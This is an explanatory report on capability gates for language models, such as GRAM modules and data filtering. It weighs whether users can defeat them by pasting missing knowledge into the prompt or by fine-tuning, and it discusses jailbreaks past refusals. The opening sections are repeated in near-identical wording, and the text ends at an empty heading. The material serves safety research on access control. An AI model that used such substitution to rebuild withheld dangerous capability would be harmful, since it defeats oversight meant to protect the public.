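# Whether load-time capability gates are worthwhile when context can partly substitute for them

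## What is a load-time capability gate, and why might context defeat it?

A load-time capability gate is a control that determines which of an AI model's capabilities are available in a particular deployment. The developer applies it at load time, while configuring the model for a user and before the model answers any request. The aim is to let one model serve people with different needs and levels of trust. A vetted biosecurity laboratory might get a version with advanced virology knowledge, while everybody else gets a version without it. But a user without the virology version could find the relevant text elsewhere and paste it into the prompt.

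Lisp, a family of programming languages that is rare compared with the mainstream ones, provides a harmless example of the problem. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a language model whose knowledge of Lisp sits mostly in a module, a separable set of the model's internal numbers that the developer can switch off or delete. They chose Lisp as a stand-in for a niche or proprietary codebase. They scored the model by its compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training run at which the ordinary model had reached the same prediction error. With all the modules on, the ratio on Lisp code was 0.84. With the Lisp module off and only the virology module on, it was 0.07, meaning the model predicted Lisp about as well as an ordinary model that has done 7% of its training.

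Suppose a developer serves that version, with the module off, and a user who wants a Lisp program pastes in the language manual and some working examples. The rest of the model can still read English, follow definitions and write code in other languages. If the resulting program is decent, the gate has achieved very little. If the program is full of elementary mistakes, or the user has to supply the manual again for every new session, the gate has achieved something, though whether it was worth building is debatable.

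The case is partly hypothetical because the method behind it, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), is a research prototype. AE Studio, a consultancy that also does AI safety research, developed it in collaboration with the AI developer Anthropic. Roland and colleagues list "figuring out how to instruction-tune" such a model (train it to follow a user's instructions) as work still to do. Anthropic writes in its plain-language account, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, that it has not applied GRAM to any production model and is not sure it ever will.

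### Knowledge in weights and knowledge in context

A model's weights are its internal numbers. Training adjusts them using an enormous body of text, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. When a model gets a question with no supporting material, it answers from its weights alone. Context is everything the model reads when answering: the prompt, uploaded files, retrieved pages and earlier turns of the conversation. In-context learning means using information or examples in the context to do a task, with no change to the weights. The user with the Lisp manual is relying on in-context learning. This report uses the term "context substitution" for supplying through context what a switched-off module would have provided.

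The same distinction matters in ordinary engineering. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, a paper about robots that keep improving after release, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) complain that people conflate editing an agent's prompt, tools or remembered context with retraining or fine-tuning it. Only retraining and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen body of text) change the agent's parameters, or weights.

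Knowledge from context doesn't last as long as knowledge in weights. The forum essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories, because everything a model learns in context vanishes when the conversation ends. Context also holds less text than a model can be trained on. The essay puts the capacity of a context window, the most a model can read at once, at hundreds of pages, while each of the four modules in the GRAM experiment on real data had roughly 40 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of specialist text to learn from. A user can't paste all that in, but may not need to, since a good manual might contain most of what a particular task calls for.

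For the gate, though, I think the difference that counts most is about control.

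## What is a load-time capability gate, and why might context defeat it?

A load-time capability gate controls which capabilities of an AI model are available in a particular deployment. The developer applies it while configuring the model for a user, before the model answers any request. The aim is to let one model serve people with different needs and levels of trust. A vetted biosecurity laboratory might get a version with advanced virology knowledge, while everybody else gets a version without it. The worry is that a user without the virology version can find the relevant text elsewhere and paste it in.

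In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a language model whose knowledge of Lisp, a less common family of programming languages, sits mostly in a module. A module is a separable set of the model's internal numbers that the developer can switch off or delete. Lisp was a harmless stand-in for a niche or proprietary codebase. They scored the model by its compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training run at which that ordinary model had reached the same prediction error. On Lisp code, the ratio was 0.84 with all four modules on, and 0.07 with the Lisp module off and only the virology module on.

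Suppose a developer serves that version, and a user who wants a Lisp program pastes in the language manual and some working examples. The module is off, but the rest of the model can still process English, apply definitions and write code in other languages, so it may be able to write Lisp from the manual. If it produces a decent program, the gate has achieved very little. If the program is full of elementary mistakes, or the user has to supply the manual again for every new session, the gate has achieved something, though it may still not have been worth building.

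The case is partly hypothetical because the method behind it, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), is a research prototype. AE Studio, a consultancy that also does AI safety research, developed it with the AI developer Anthropic. Roland and colleagues list instruction-tuning (training a model to follow a user's requests) among the things they have yet to work out for GRAM. In its plain-language account, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic says that no production model uses GRAM and that perhaps none ever will.

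### Knowledge in weights and knowledge in context

A model's weights are its internal numbers, which are adjusted during training on a large body of text and stay fixed in ordinary use. A model relies on its weights alone when it answers a question without supporting material. Context is everything the model reads when answering, including the prompt, uploaded files, retrieved pages and earlier turns of the conversation. In-context learning means using information or examples in the context to do a task, without changing the weights, as the user with the Lisp manual does. Context substitution means using in-context learning to get around a gate, by supplying in the context what a switched-off module would have provided.

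Engineers make the same distinction for reasons unrelated to misuse. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, a paper about robots that keep improving after release, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out that people often conflate editing an agent's prompt, tools or remembered context, which leaves its weights unchanged, with retraining or fine-tuning it, which changes them. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen body of text.

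Knowledge that a model gains from context vanishes when the conversation ends, which the forum essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories. Context also holds a limited amount of text. The same essay puts the capacity of a context window, the most a model can take in at once, at hundreds of pages. In the GRAM experiment with Lisp, each module had roughly 40 million tokens (words or word fragments) of specialist text to learn from. Few users could paste in that much, but they may not need to, because a good manual might contain most of what a particular task requires.

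For a gate, the most important difference between weights and context is who controls them. The developer sets the weights, but the user fills much of the context, so a gate on the weights doesn't stop the user from supplying the missing information in context. Gates are also designed to preserve the model's general performance when a module is removed, which is their main appeal. That performance includes the ability to understand and apply a technical document, which context substitution needs.

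Research on continual learning, the effort to build models that keep learning after release, has not settled how far context can substitute for weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, another forum essay, proposes that context plus some form of stored memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. It states only fair confidence in this view and is not based on a thorough literature review. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe that the field now largely treats continual learning as context management, and their title raises the question of when that stops being enough. Neither work is about security. But if assistants can pick up a new job from notes, a user could probably replace a missing module in the same way.

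### Weights, text and access

Gates are exposed to this problem in different ways, depending on what they withhold. A gate can withhold weights, as with the Lisp module; text, such as a package of instructions that the system loads on demand; or access to tools, credentials and private data.

Text and access often travel together, and a documentation page for a software library has both in one example. Pydantic's *On-Demand Capabilities* describes a customer-support agent with a bundle for handling refunds. Until the bundle loads, the model sees only a one-line catalogue entry. Loading it adds an instruction, to confirm the order ID before issuing a refund, and a tool called refund_status that looks up an order. (The model itself requests the bundle in the middle of a run, mainly to save tokens and avoid a cluttered list of tools, so this is not a load-time gate or a security measure. It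 only serves to show what such a bundle contains.)

Anyone could type the refund instruction into a prompt, and the model would then have exactly what the bundle would have supplied. The text isn't secret either. Pydantic warns developers that instructions loaded this way end up in the message history, including the copy that may reach the customer's side. A gate that withholds only such text fails once someone has it.

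The refund_status tool is different because, in a real system, it connects the model to the shop's records, and text in the prompt can't create that connection. A user can paste in a claim that the shop refunded order ABC-123 on the first of May, and the model may repeat it, but it hasn't looked anything up. The same goes for a password or permission to issue payments. Someone who holds a private record can paste it in, but that person already had access to it.

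Pasted text can fully replace withheld text, but it can't replace withheld access. Whether it can replace withheld weights is less clear, and that is where the dispute lies. A module is trained on text, much of it published. Roland and colleagues took their virology data from a public repository of biomedical literature and their Lisp from a public collection of source code. In that sense a module resembles an instruction package that anyone could reassemble. But training on millions of tokens may give a model something that reading a few hundred pages does not, such as fluency with the idioms of a language or a sense of which approach usually fails. Defenders of gates think a module partly consists of something like this, while sceptics treat it as if it were text.

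### How a gate differs from refusals and classifiers

AI companies already restrict misuse by other means. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and separate classifiers screen its inputs and outputs. Roland and colleagues describe both as "behavioral layers on top of knowledge the model still has". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model past its restrictions, and it can expose that knowledge. Developers also have to retune the layers for every release, and Anthropic concedes that refusals and classifiers are difficult to make robust without making the model worse at harmless requests.

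A gate over weights changes what an attacker has to do. When the model already knows Lisp, a jailbreak prompt only has to get the model to use that knowledge. If the Lisp module is absent, someone has to find the manual, pick out the relevant parts and notice when the resulting program is wrong, even if the jailbreak overcomes every refusal.

Companies also vet users and give some of them access to stronger models. They grant access to a whole model per account, so a user gets either every capability or a weaker model across the board. A gate over modules can grant access to individual modules instead. This follows the security principle of least privilege, under which people receive only the permissions their task requires. The research agenda *Selective modularity* sketches the same idea, with versions of a model that differ in their capabilities and an access system that controls who gets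 which version.

The most direct way to keep a capability out of a model is data filtering, which removes material on a topic from the training data so that the model never learns it. Each filtered training run produces one fixed model, so a developer who wanted every combination of four sensitive subjects would need sixteen runs, which Roland and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive for the largest models. GRAM gets all sixteen configurations from a single run by steering what the model learns about each subject into that subject's module. Because GRAM is meant to imitate filtering, arguments about whether filtering still works when context can supply the missing material also apply to GRAM.

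### Hosted and open-weight models

Users reach a hosted model through the developer's servers, where the developer can check inputs and outputs. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and change. A current example is Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came close to the performance of the leading American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

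Whether a model's weights are open or closed decides which safeguards are available. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on data filtering, explains that developers can put monitors and filters around a closed model, while people downstream can modify an open one however they like. It also surveys existing techniques for making open models resistant to tampering, and reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undid them. EleutherAI's summary of the paper notes that users can fine-tune away refusals too, since developers designed traditional safeguards for models behind a server.

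On a hosted model, a gate is a switch that lets the developer turn the Lisp module on for one customer and off for another. For an open-weight release, the developer deletes the module before publishing the weights. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, a promotional newsletter, presents this kind of deletion as a step towards open models that are also safe. In both cases, the user can still paste a Lisp manual into the prompt. The manual passes through the developer's servers if the model is hosted, but stays on the user's machine if the model is downloaded.

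### The exchange over GRAM

A short exchange on the July 2026 forum page for Roland and colleagues' work is a good summary of the dispute. The question is whether GRAM remains useful once models can learn continually and re-derive any knowledge they are missing, and the reply is that it does. It is unclear who wrote the reply, so it is best judged on its merits and not taken as the GRAM team's position.

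According to the reply, if context defeats GRAM, it also defeats data filtering. It then focuses on in-context learning, using the example of a user who gives an advanced model a huge amount of virology material so that the model can work out something dangerous from it.

The developer of a closed model can monitor the context and flag material that could substitute for the gated capability before the model gives a dangerous answer. In the Lisp case, a manual in the prompt is a visible sign of what the user is after, whereas a user with the module could ask a short question that reveals much less. This monitoring works only if the model is hosted and the developer recognises the material when it arrives.

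The other point is about the resources a user needs. The wording is loose, but it seems to mean that, for safety, making a user supply the missing knowledge is never worse than building it in. The reply makes a stronger claim about compute, that the gate is strictly better because a user without the module may have to feed in millions of tokens.

The reasoning behind "never worse" is that users can paste anything into the model with the module on that they could paste with it off, so switching the module off removes options and adds none. If C_on and C_off are the least effort needed to get a given result from the model with the module on and off, then C_off ≥ C_on. This inequality doesn't specify the size of the gap, which might be a month of work or the minute it takes to upload a file. It also applies to honest users, such as a student who wants to learn Lisp from the model and must make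 the extra effort unless the developer grants the module.

Sceptics can accept the inequality and still think that gates offer little. In a post on the same forum, O'Brien argues that data filtering is not enough to make open-weight models safe, because attackers can fine-tune the model on the relevant material or provide it in context. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will not hold up as models improve. A robust solution would have to stop the model from learning the target knowledge or reasoning about it in context, which O'Brien regards as an unsolved scientific problem. This criticism is narrower than the claim that filtering is pointless, and it concerns open-weight models, which the reply's claim about monitoring was never meant to cover.

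The reply also leaves part of the original question unanswered. A strong enough model might make up for a missing module without a manual, by working out a good deal of Lisp from its knowledge of other languages, so a monitor would have no manual to catch in the prompt. And a model that learned continually, by updating its own weights from what it reads, would need the manual only once instead of in every session. Roland and colleagues list neither possibility among their open questions, which include whether GRAM would work in production and whether dangerous knowledge can be separated from general knowledge at all.

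## What does switching off a module remove from a model?

How much a user must replace through context depends on what the model lacks when the module is off. In GRAM, that depends on how training divides what the model learns, for example from a virology paper, between the virology module and the rest of the model.

### How GRAM fills a module and deletes it

A transformer, the standard type of language model, is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward part, the MLP, which processes the result. Roland and colleagues keep the ordinary MLP, which they call the core, and add a small auxiliary MLP beside it for each sensitive subject. In their model with 800 million parameters (individual weights), each of the 24 layers has a core MLP 6,400 units wide and auxiliary MLPs 640 units wide. The virology module consists of the 24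 auxiliary MLPs for virology, which together have about 49 million parameters.

Each layer adds up the outputs of the blocks that are active:

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + m₃E₃(h_in) + m₄E₄(h_in) + m₅E₅(h_in)

Here h_in is the input to the layer's MLP part, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E₅ are the blocks for the four subjects. Each m is 1 if the developer has switched that module on and 0 if not. The core has no switch. Deleting a module means setting its m to 0 in every layer or removing its weights, which leaves the sum with one fewer term.

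Virology ends up in the virology block because of the training rule, not because of this sum. The model learns from text in batches, each labelled by subject. On a virology batch, the core and the virology block both help to predict the text, and the other three modules stay off. The virology block always learns from the result. The general weights (the core MLPs, the attention parts and everything else that all subjects share) learn from it with a probability that Roland and colleagues call the auxiliary spread, which they set to 0.5 in the 800-million-parameter model.

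Training on a batch of ordinary text always updates the general weights. With probability 0.2, it also switches on and updates a randomly chosen module, so that the model learns to work with and without modules.

Half of the virology batches therefore change the general weights. GRAM deliberately lets some specialist knowledge into these weights, because keeping it all out makes both the general weights and the modules worse.

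### The compute ratio

The prediction error behind the compute ratio is the model's loss on the next token of a text (lower is better). Raw losses are hard to compare across subjects, which is why Roland and colleagues convert them. Let s(ℓ) be the training step at which the baseline, an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data, reached a loss of ℓ on some subject. Then

compute ratio = s(final loss of the model under test) / s(final loss of the baseline)

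To find s(ℓ), they measure the baseline's loss about 100 times during training and fit the curve L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α). Solving for s gives s(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀. The curve has no lower limit above zero, so a model with lower loss than the baseline gets a ratio above 1.

In an invented example, the baseline trains for 100,000 steps and finishes with a loss of 3.00 on Lisp code, and the fitted curve has α = 0.1 and s₀ = 0. With its Lisp module off, a model has a loss of 3.30. The baseline reached that loss at step 100,000 × (3.00/3.30)^10, or about 38,600, so the ratio is 0.39. A 10% higher loss corresponds to losing 61% of the training run because loss falls very slowly late in training. A ratio of 0.39 therefore doesn't mean that the model has learned 39% of Lisp or would get 39% of Lisp exercises right.

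### Children's stories

The first experiment used SimpleStories, a set of about two million short machine-written children's stories sorted into 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave a module to each of the first four topics in alphabetical order (deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions) and treated the other 44 as core. The model had only 26 million parameters. For comparison, they trained five filtered models from scratch, one on the core topics alone and four on the core topics plus one extra topic each.

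They also tried two methods that take less compute. In the first, the developer trains a model on core data only, freezes it, and then trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of add-on matrices, for each topic. The second, MaxEnt, is an unlearning method. It starts from a finished model trained on all the data and trains it further to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted topics while still performing well on the rest.

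The last column of the table shows each model's results after Roland and colleagues, acting as the attacker, fine-tuned it for 75 steps on 128 text samples from a forgotten topic.

| Method | Core topics | Retained topic | Forgotten topics | Forgotten topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
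| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM is within 0.02 of data filtering in every column. LoRA forgets more, but it is also clearly worse on the core topics. With MaxEnt, a little fine-tuning brings the knowledge back almost completely, so the method seems to have hidden it more than removed it.

### Why a forgotten topic doesn't score zero

The ratio of 0.77 on forgotten topics is close to the 0.78 scored by the filtered models, which had never seen a story on those topics, so it doesn't show that the removal failed. Both scores are high because a story about aliens is still mostly made up of sentences about children, houses and feelings, which a model can learn to predict from the other 44 topics.

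A further test on the story model supports this. When Roland and colleagues set the auxiliary spread to 0, so that specialist batches never updated the general weights, the forgotten topics still scored 0.69. Raising the spread to 1 increased their score to 0.89. So most of the score comes from general knowledge, and leakage during training adds to it. Raising the spread also increased the core ratio from 0.90 to 0.97 and the retained ratio from 0.88 to 1.04, and a developer who isolates a topic strictly gives up these gains.

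Switching off a module mainly affects words related to its topic. Roland and colleagues took a sentence about the latency of a herpes virus and compared the loss on each token with and without the virology module. Without the module, the loss rose on words like "latency", "expression" and "viral", but hardly changed on grammar and everyday vocabulary. They picked such sentences as illustrations. The story model behaves similarly. Given an opening in which a boy hears a strange whirring before dawn, the model with the alien module continues with a small glowing alien in the yard. Without the module, it writes a coherent story about tiny robots working in the fields.

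How much of a model's ability in a subject survives switching off that subject's module depends on how much the subject shares with the rest of the data. Lisp, with a ratio of 0.07, evidently shares much less with the core than one kind of children's story does with another.

### Four real subjects

The 800-million-parameter model learned from 16 billion tokens of core text (educational web pages, code other than Lisp, and general scientific papers) and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. The general papers were a control. Without them, a model might do badly on virology papers only because it had never seen the layout of a scientific paper.

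GRAM and LoRA both scored close to data filtering on core, retained and forgotten subjects. With the virology module on, the virology score reached about 0.98 for GRAM and 0.95 for LoRA. The developer can also turn a module partly on by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. As that number increases, the score on the module's subject rises smoothly while the core score stays flat, so a gate could have intermediate settings.

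In the fine-tuning attack, Roland and colleagues trained each model on 512 passages from a forgotten subject, about half a million tokens or 1.3% of what the baseline had seen on that subject. They allowed up to 200 passes over the sample and kept the best result. MaxEnt again lost most of its effect, while GRAM, LoRA and filtering kept much more of theirs. Roland and colleagues describe this attacker as limited, and expect even filtered models to recover partially when the attacker has much more data or compute.

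This is not evidence about context, because a gate could hold up well against half a million tokens of fine-tuning and still fail against two pages in the prompt. Fine-tuning on a sample of virology papers has to improve the model's predictions across the whole subject before the score moves much, while a user with one question needs only the passage that answers it.

One reason to use GRAM despite LoRA's good results is that GRAM modules combine better. With all four modules on, GRAM did as well on virology as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with all four on together. LoRA got worse in every category when Roland and colleagues added up several adapters. They can't yet clearly explain the difference. They also warn that their setting, with little specialist data and a single pass over it, favours LoRA.

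### When half the labels are missing

Everything so far assumes that the developer knows the subject of every document, which isn't realistic for trillions of tokens from the web. Training on an unlabelled virology paper would put knowledge of virology into the general weights.

Roland and colleagues tested this with 400-million-parameter models by hiding half of the labels. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled half as ordinary text, while GRAM switched on all its modules for unlabelled batches and updated every weight. With all modules off afterwards, GRAM's score on the forgotten subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. The core ratio was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for filtering. GRAM's result required a slightly smaller core and much smaller modules than in the main experiment.

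The likely explanation is an effect called absorption. Labelled batches first make the virology block good at virology. When the model later trains on an unlabelled virology paper, that block already does most of the relevant computation, so most of the learning happens there too.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how strong absorption can be. They used a related method to try to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. When a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the general weights learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, which is less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

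This is probably the best argument for modules over filtering, since filtering can't correct for a document that its classifier missed. But real labelling mistakes won't be spread evenly. A classifier is more likely to miss virology that doesn't look like virology, and Roland and colleagues list errors of that kind as an open question.

### Larger models

In the scaling experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and increased the data in proportion, up to 99 billion core tokens. They kept virology on and the other three subjects off. The compute ratio on the forgotten subjects fell as the models grew, and GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering throughout. They suggest the ratio fell because small baselines mostly learn general language from specialist text, while large ones also learn the specialist content, which the gated model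 can't get elsewhere. The two largest sizes were each run only once, and GRAM's score on retained virology at 5 billion parameters was too high because of a training setting they hadn't adjusted.

Recovery after fine-tuning also shrank as models got larger, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the attacker always got the same half a million tokens. Based on the experiment's proportions, that was about a fifth of the specialist text on each subject for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed budget explains part of the trend.

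A more important caveat, which Roland and colleagues give in their blog post, is that the ratios are relative to a baseline of the same size, and in absolute terms the bigger models are still better at the forgotten subjects. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a small model has a loss of 3.0 on nuclear physics with the module on and 3.2 with it off, and a large model has 2.4 and 2.8. The gap is twice as big for the large model, so the gate looks more effective. But the large model with its module off predicts nuclear physics better than the small model with its module on.

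For context substitution, a gated model's absolute level of capability matters more than how far it lags behind the ungated version, because a user only needs it to do the job with the right document in the prompt. Larger models are also generally better at using documents. The falling ratio is good news about what the weights contain, but it doesn't show whether the gate gets harder to bypass.

### What GRAM costs

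GRAM's single training run takes the same compute as an ordinary one, while the five filtered models in the 800-million-parameter experiment took five times as much. Each module adds 10% to the size of the MLPs, so storing all four adds 40%. A request that uses one module activates only that module's extra weights.

The practical burden is harder to quantify. Roland and colleagues say that using GRAM in production would take significant effort and add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid. They haven't tested it at the scale of those developers' models, and they don't know whether instruction-tuning would strengthen or weaken the separation. They also measured only loss, which usually predicts performance on real tasks but may not fully capture it.

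Removing a dangerous subject can also damage a model's knowledge of useful related ones. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on the English Wikipedia, and converted the losses into equivalent training compute, much as the compute ratio does. A filter that removed only biology articles set the model back by 7% on medicine, chemistry and environmental topics. A stricter filter that also removed those topics set it back by 67%.

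### Other ways to build a gate

Shilov and colleagues used selective gradient masking (SGTM) in that experiment, which is a stricter method than GRAM. It reserves a small part of the existing network instead of adding blocks, in this case one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer. Text labelled as biology can update only the reserved part. That part is off when the model trains on text labelled as something else, so the model learns to work without it. Unlabelled text trains the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

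SGTM reduced the model's knowledge of biology slightly more than either filter did. It set the model back by 38% on neighbouring subjects, which fell between the results for the two filters. On general knowledge, the setback was equivalent to losing 5% or 6% of the training compute. Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on data that was half biology until they matched an ordinary model's loss on the subject. A model treated with RMU, another unlearning method, needed 13 million biology tokens. The SGTM model and the strictly filtered one each needed 92 million, about two-thirds of the biology in the original training data, so the attacker is more or less teaching the subject again from the beginning.

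The strictness weakens the model that trusted users get. Even with the reserved weights still in place, the SGTM model was only about as good at biology as an ordinary model that had completed 15% of its training. Looser versions of the method did much better. A gate that separates a subject perfectly is of little use if a vetted laboratory then gets a poor virology model.

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, restrict the amount of computation instead of a subject. Their nested least-privilege networks replace a large weight matrix W with the product of two smaller ones, B and A, and use only the first g columns of B and the first g rows of A:

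W(g) = B_g A_g

A larger g allows everything a smaller g allows and more, so the developer can use it to set a privilege level for each user or request. When a 1-billion-parameter model had to check whether brackets matched, it did worse as g fell, especially on the hardest examples. With a smaller model, Rauba and colleagues found settings for individual layers that lowered scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology together, while scores in other subjects held up. But the full weights are still there, and the researchers warn that users may be able to recover suppressed capabilities through adaptive prompting or fine-tuning.

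If g were low enough, this kind of gate might also make the model worse at using a pasted document, which GRAM is designed to avoid. That would make context a weaker substitute, but it would also give honest users a weaker assistant. Rauba and colleagues don't test whether this happens.

### A guarantee about training data

The evidence for the gates described so far comes from measurements, but Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) offer a formal guarantee in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*. Their main example is a company that wants a coding assistant trained on all its internal code, although each engineer may see only some of it. They divide the training data into domains, such as one per code repository, and train a separate expert, a small add-on to a shared public model, on each. For each query, the system combines the most relevant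 experts from among those the engineer may use. Even the choice of experts uses no information from the forbidden domains.

The property they guarantee is called non-interference. Let a be the set of domains a user may access, x the query, and M_D(a, x) the probabilities that a model trained on data D gives to each possible output. Non-interference requires that

if D and D′ agree on every domain in a, then M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x) for every query x

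Under this standard, the company could replace all the forbidden code with something else and retrain, and the engineer would get exactly the same answers. GRAM doesn't meet it because half of the specialist batches in its main experiment change weights that everybody shares.

The guarantee is also practical. Tiwari and colleagues tested the design with 50 Reddit communities and 79 code repositories as domains. Compared with a model trained only on public data, the design improved prediction by 38% on the Reddit text and by 44% to 62% on code, and added at most 1.9% to the response time.

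But the same x appears on both sides of the equation, so the definition covers what the model learned in training and doesn't limit what a user types. Suppose a user without access to the Lisp expert pastes in a Lisp manual and gets a working program. The manual is part of x, and replacing the company's Lisp archive wouldn't change the answer. Non-interference therefore holds perfectly, even though the user has the program.

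A guarantee about where the model's knowledge came from is fine for the purpose Tiwari and colleagues have in mind, because an engineer without permission to see a repository usually has no copy of it to paste into the prompt. The guarantee is worth much less for published virology, because the text is in libraries and on the internet.

They do discuss documents that the system itself retrieves into a model's context, and leave those to ordinary access controls. They expect context to work well for small amounts of information, such as the answer to a specific question, and further training to work better for absorbing a lot of material or merging several fields. If they are right, a gate withholds little from someone who lacks one fact and much more from someone who lacks a whole discipline. They present their expectation as intuition, though, and their experiments don't test it.

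### The missing test

Researchers could settle this question by switching a module off, putting the missing material in the prompt and checking how much of the capability comes back. GRAM's published results don't include this test. The main text of Roland and colleagues' paper reports loss and recovery after fine-tuning, and the appendices add training details, more story topics, different settings, sample stories and the word-by-word analysis.

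The models in the paper weren't well suited to it either. The 800-million-parameter model could read at most 1,024 tokens, a page or two of text, and hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Loss reflects context to some extent, since the model predicts each word of a virology paper partly from the words before it. But the published ratios average over all positions, so they don't show whether a gated model catches up as it reads further into a paper.

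A proper test would ask a larger, instruction-trained model the same questions with the module on and off, each with and without the relevant passage in the prompt. If the passage closed most of the gap between on and off, the sceptics would be largely right about tasks of that kind. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be vulnerable to attacks that supply the missing information in the prompt, because earlier work found that filtered models are, and they recommend it only as one layer of defence.

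## How much of a missing capability can context restore?

The argument that context can restore a removed capability is older than GRAM. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) made it about machine unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. Researchers first developed unlearning for privacy, so that people could withdraw their data. Others later adopted it to control what models can do, on the theory that nobody can misuse knowledge a model doesn't have. Shumailov and colleagues dispute that theory, but don't address the use of unlearning for privacy.

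### The argument from building blocks

Their example is a model that knows six simple features: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. Something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. If the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still has all six features, because it needs them for cats and zebras. A user can restore the concept by typing that a tiger is a big, striped cat. The developer could also remove stripes, but that would make the model worse at identifying zebras.

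In symbols, let M be the original model, M̂ the model after the removal, and X̂ the material that the developer wanted gone. The claim is that

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

so that, with the right prompt, the altered model gives about the same results as the original.

Shumailov and colleagues apply this argument even to exact unlearning, which produces a model indistinguishable from one that never trained on the data. No removal method can do better, so if context can restore a capability after exact unlearning, it can also restore one after approximate unlearning. The argument also applies to data filtering and GRAM.

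The paper is purely conceptual, and the tiger is a favourable case because one short sentence combines concepts the model already has. Learning Lisp from a prompt takes many interdependent definitions, and a good programmer also has habits that no manual lists. Shumailov and colleagues concede that models can't solve every task perfectly from a description. Their argument makes it very plausible that context can restore some of a missing capability, but it gives no way to predict how much.

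The test that GRAM still lacks would put a number on this. Let A_on be the score on a set of tasks with the module on, A_off the score with it off, and A_ctx the score with it off and the relevant text in the prompt. The share of the capability that context restores is

r = (A_ctx − A_off) / (A_on − A_off)

With hypothetical scores of 80%, 30% and 70%, r is 0.8. r can exceed 1 because a page that states the answer may help more than a module that only makes the answer more likely.

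### When the prompt contains the answer

The experiment closest to this measurement is in *Deep Ignorance*, which trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some on unfiltered text and others on text filtered to remove documents containing terms associated with biological threats. To avoid handling dangerous material, it tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice benchmark of harmless knowledge from neighbouring areas of biology.

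Without any help, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered one, but the gap was modest. The researchers first removed 405 questions, almost a third of the benchmark, because three other models could pick the right answer without seeing the question. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the most heavily filtered one about 35%, where guessing would give 25%. In a stricter format, where the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options, the scores were 36% and 24%, so the filtered model did no better than chance. The unfiltered model also had little expertise, which limits how much there was to restore.

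To test the effect of context, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write a multiple-choice question from each of 1,000 abstracts of biology papers on the filtered topics. An expert should know the answer without the abstract, and a non-expert should find the question hard without it and trivial with it. The researchers tested each model twice, closed-book with only the question and open-book with the abstract in the prompt.

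The filtered and unfiltered models both did well when given the abstract. Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights but hadn't affected the filtered models' ability to find a fact in a paragraph.

That is a narrow skill, though. An abstract is short, the answer is somewhere in it, and the model only has to choose between four options. By design, someone who had never studied biology could do the same. The result shows that a filtered model can look things up, and it would be a mistake to read it as evidence that the model had regained the field. (The test may be a little harder than this suggests. The instructions to Claude asked for challenging, PhD-level questions that needed "deep understanding" and background knowledge, which is hard to square with "trivial". Some questions probably require more than matching words, but an overall score can't show how the models did on those.)

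Context helps the model most when the abstract contains the answer, but a user who pasted in that abstract could have read the answer there. The model may therefore give very little help to someone seeking to misuse it. *Deep Ignorance* makes a similar point about models with search tools, which probably offer limited uplift because people can use the search tool themselves.

Based on this result, the researchers also suggest that the developer of a hosted model could train on filtered data, keep the specialist material in a database, and connect the database only for trusted users. This would gate access to text instead of weights. It would work for a company's private documents, but much less well for published biology, which an untrusted user can find and paste into the prompt.

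### Interfering with the reading itself

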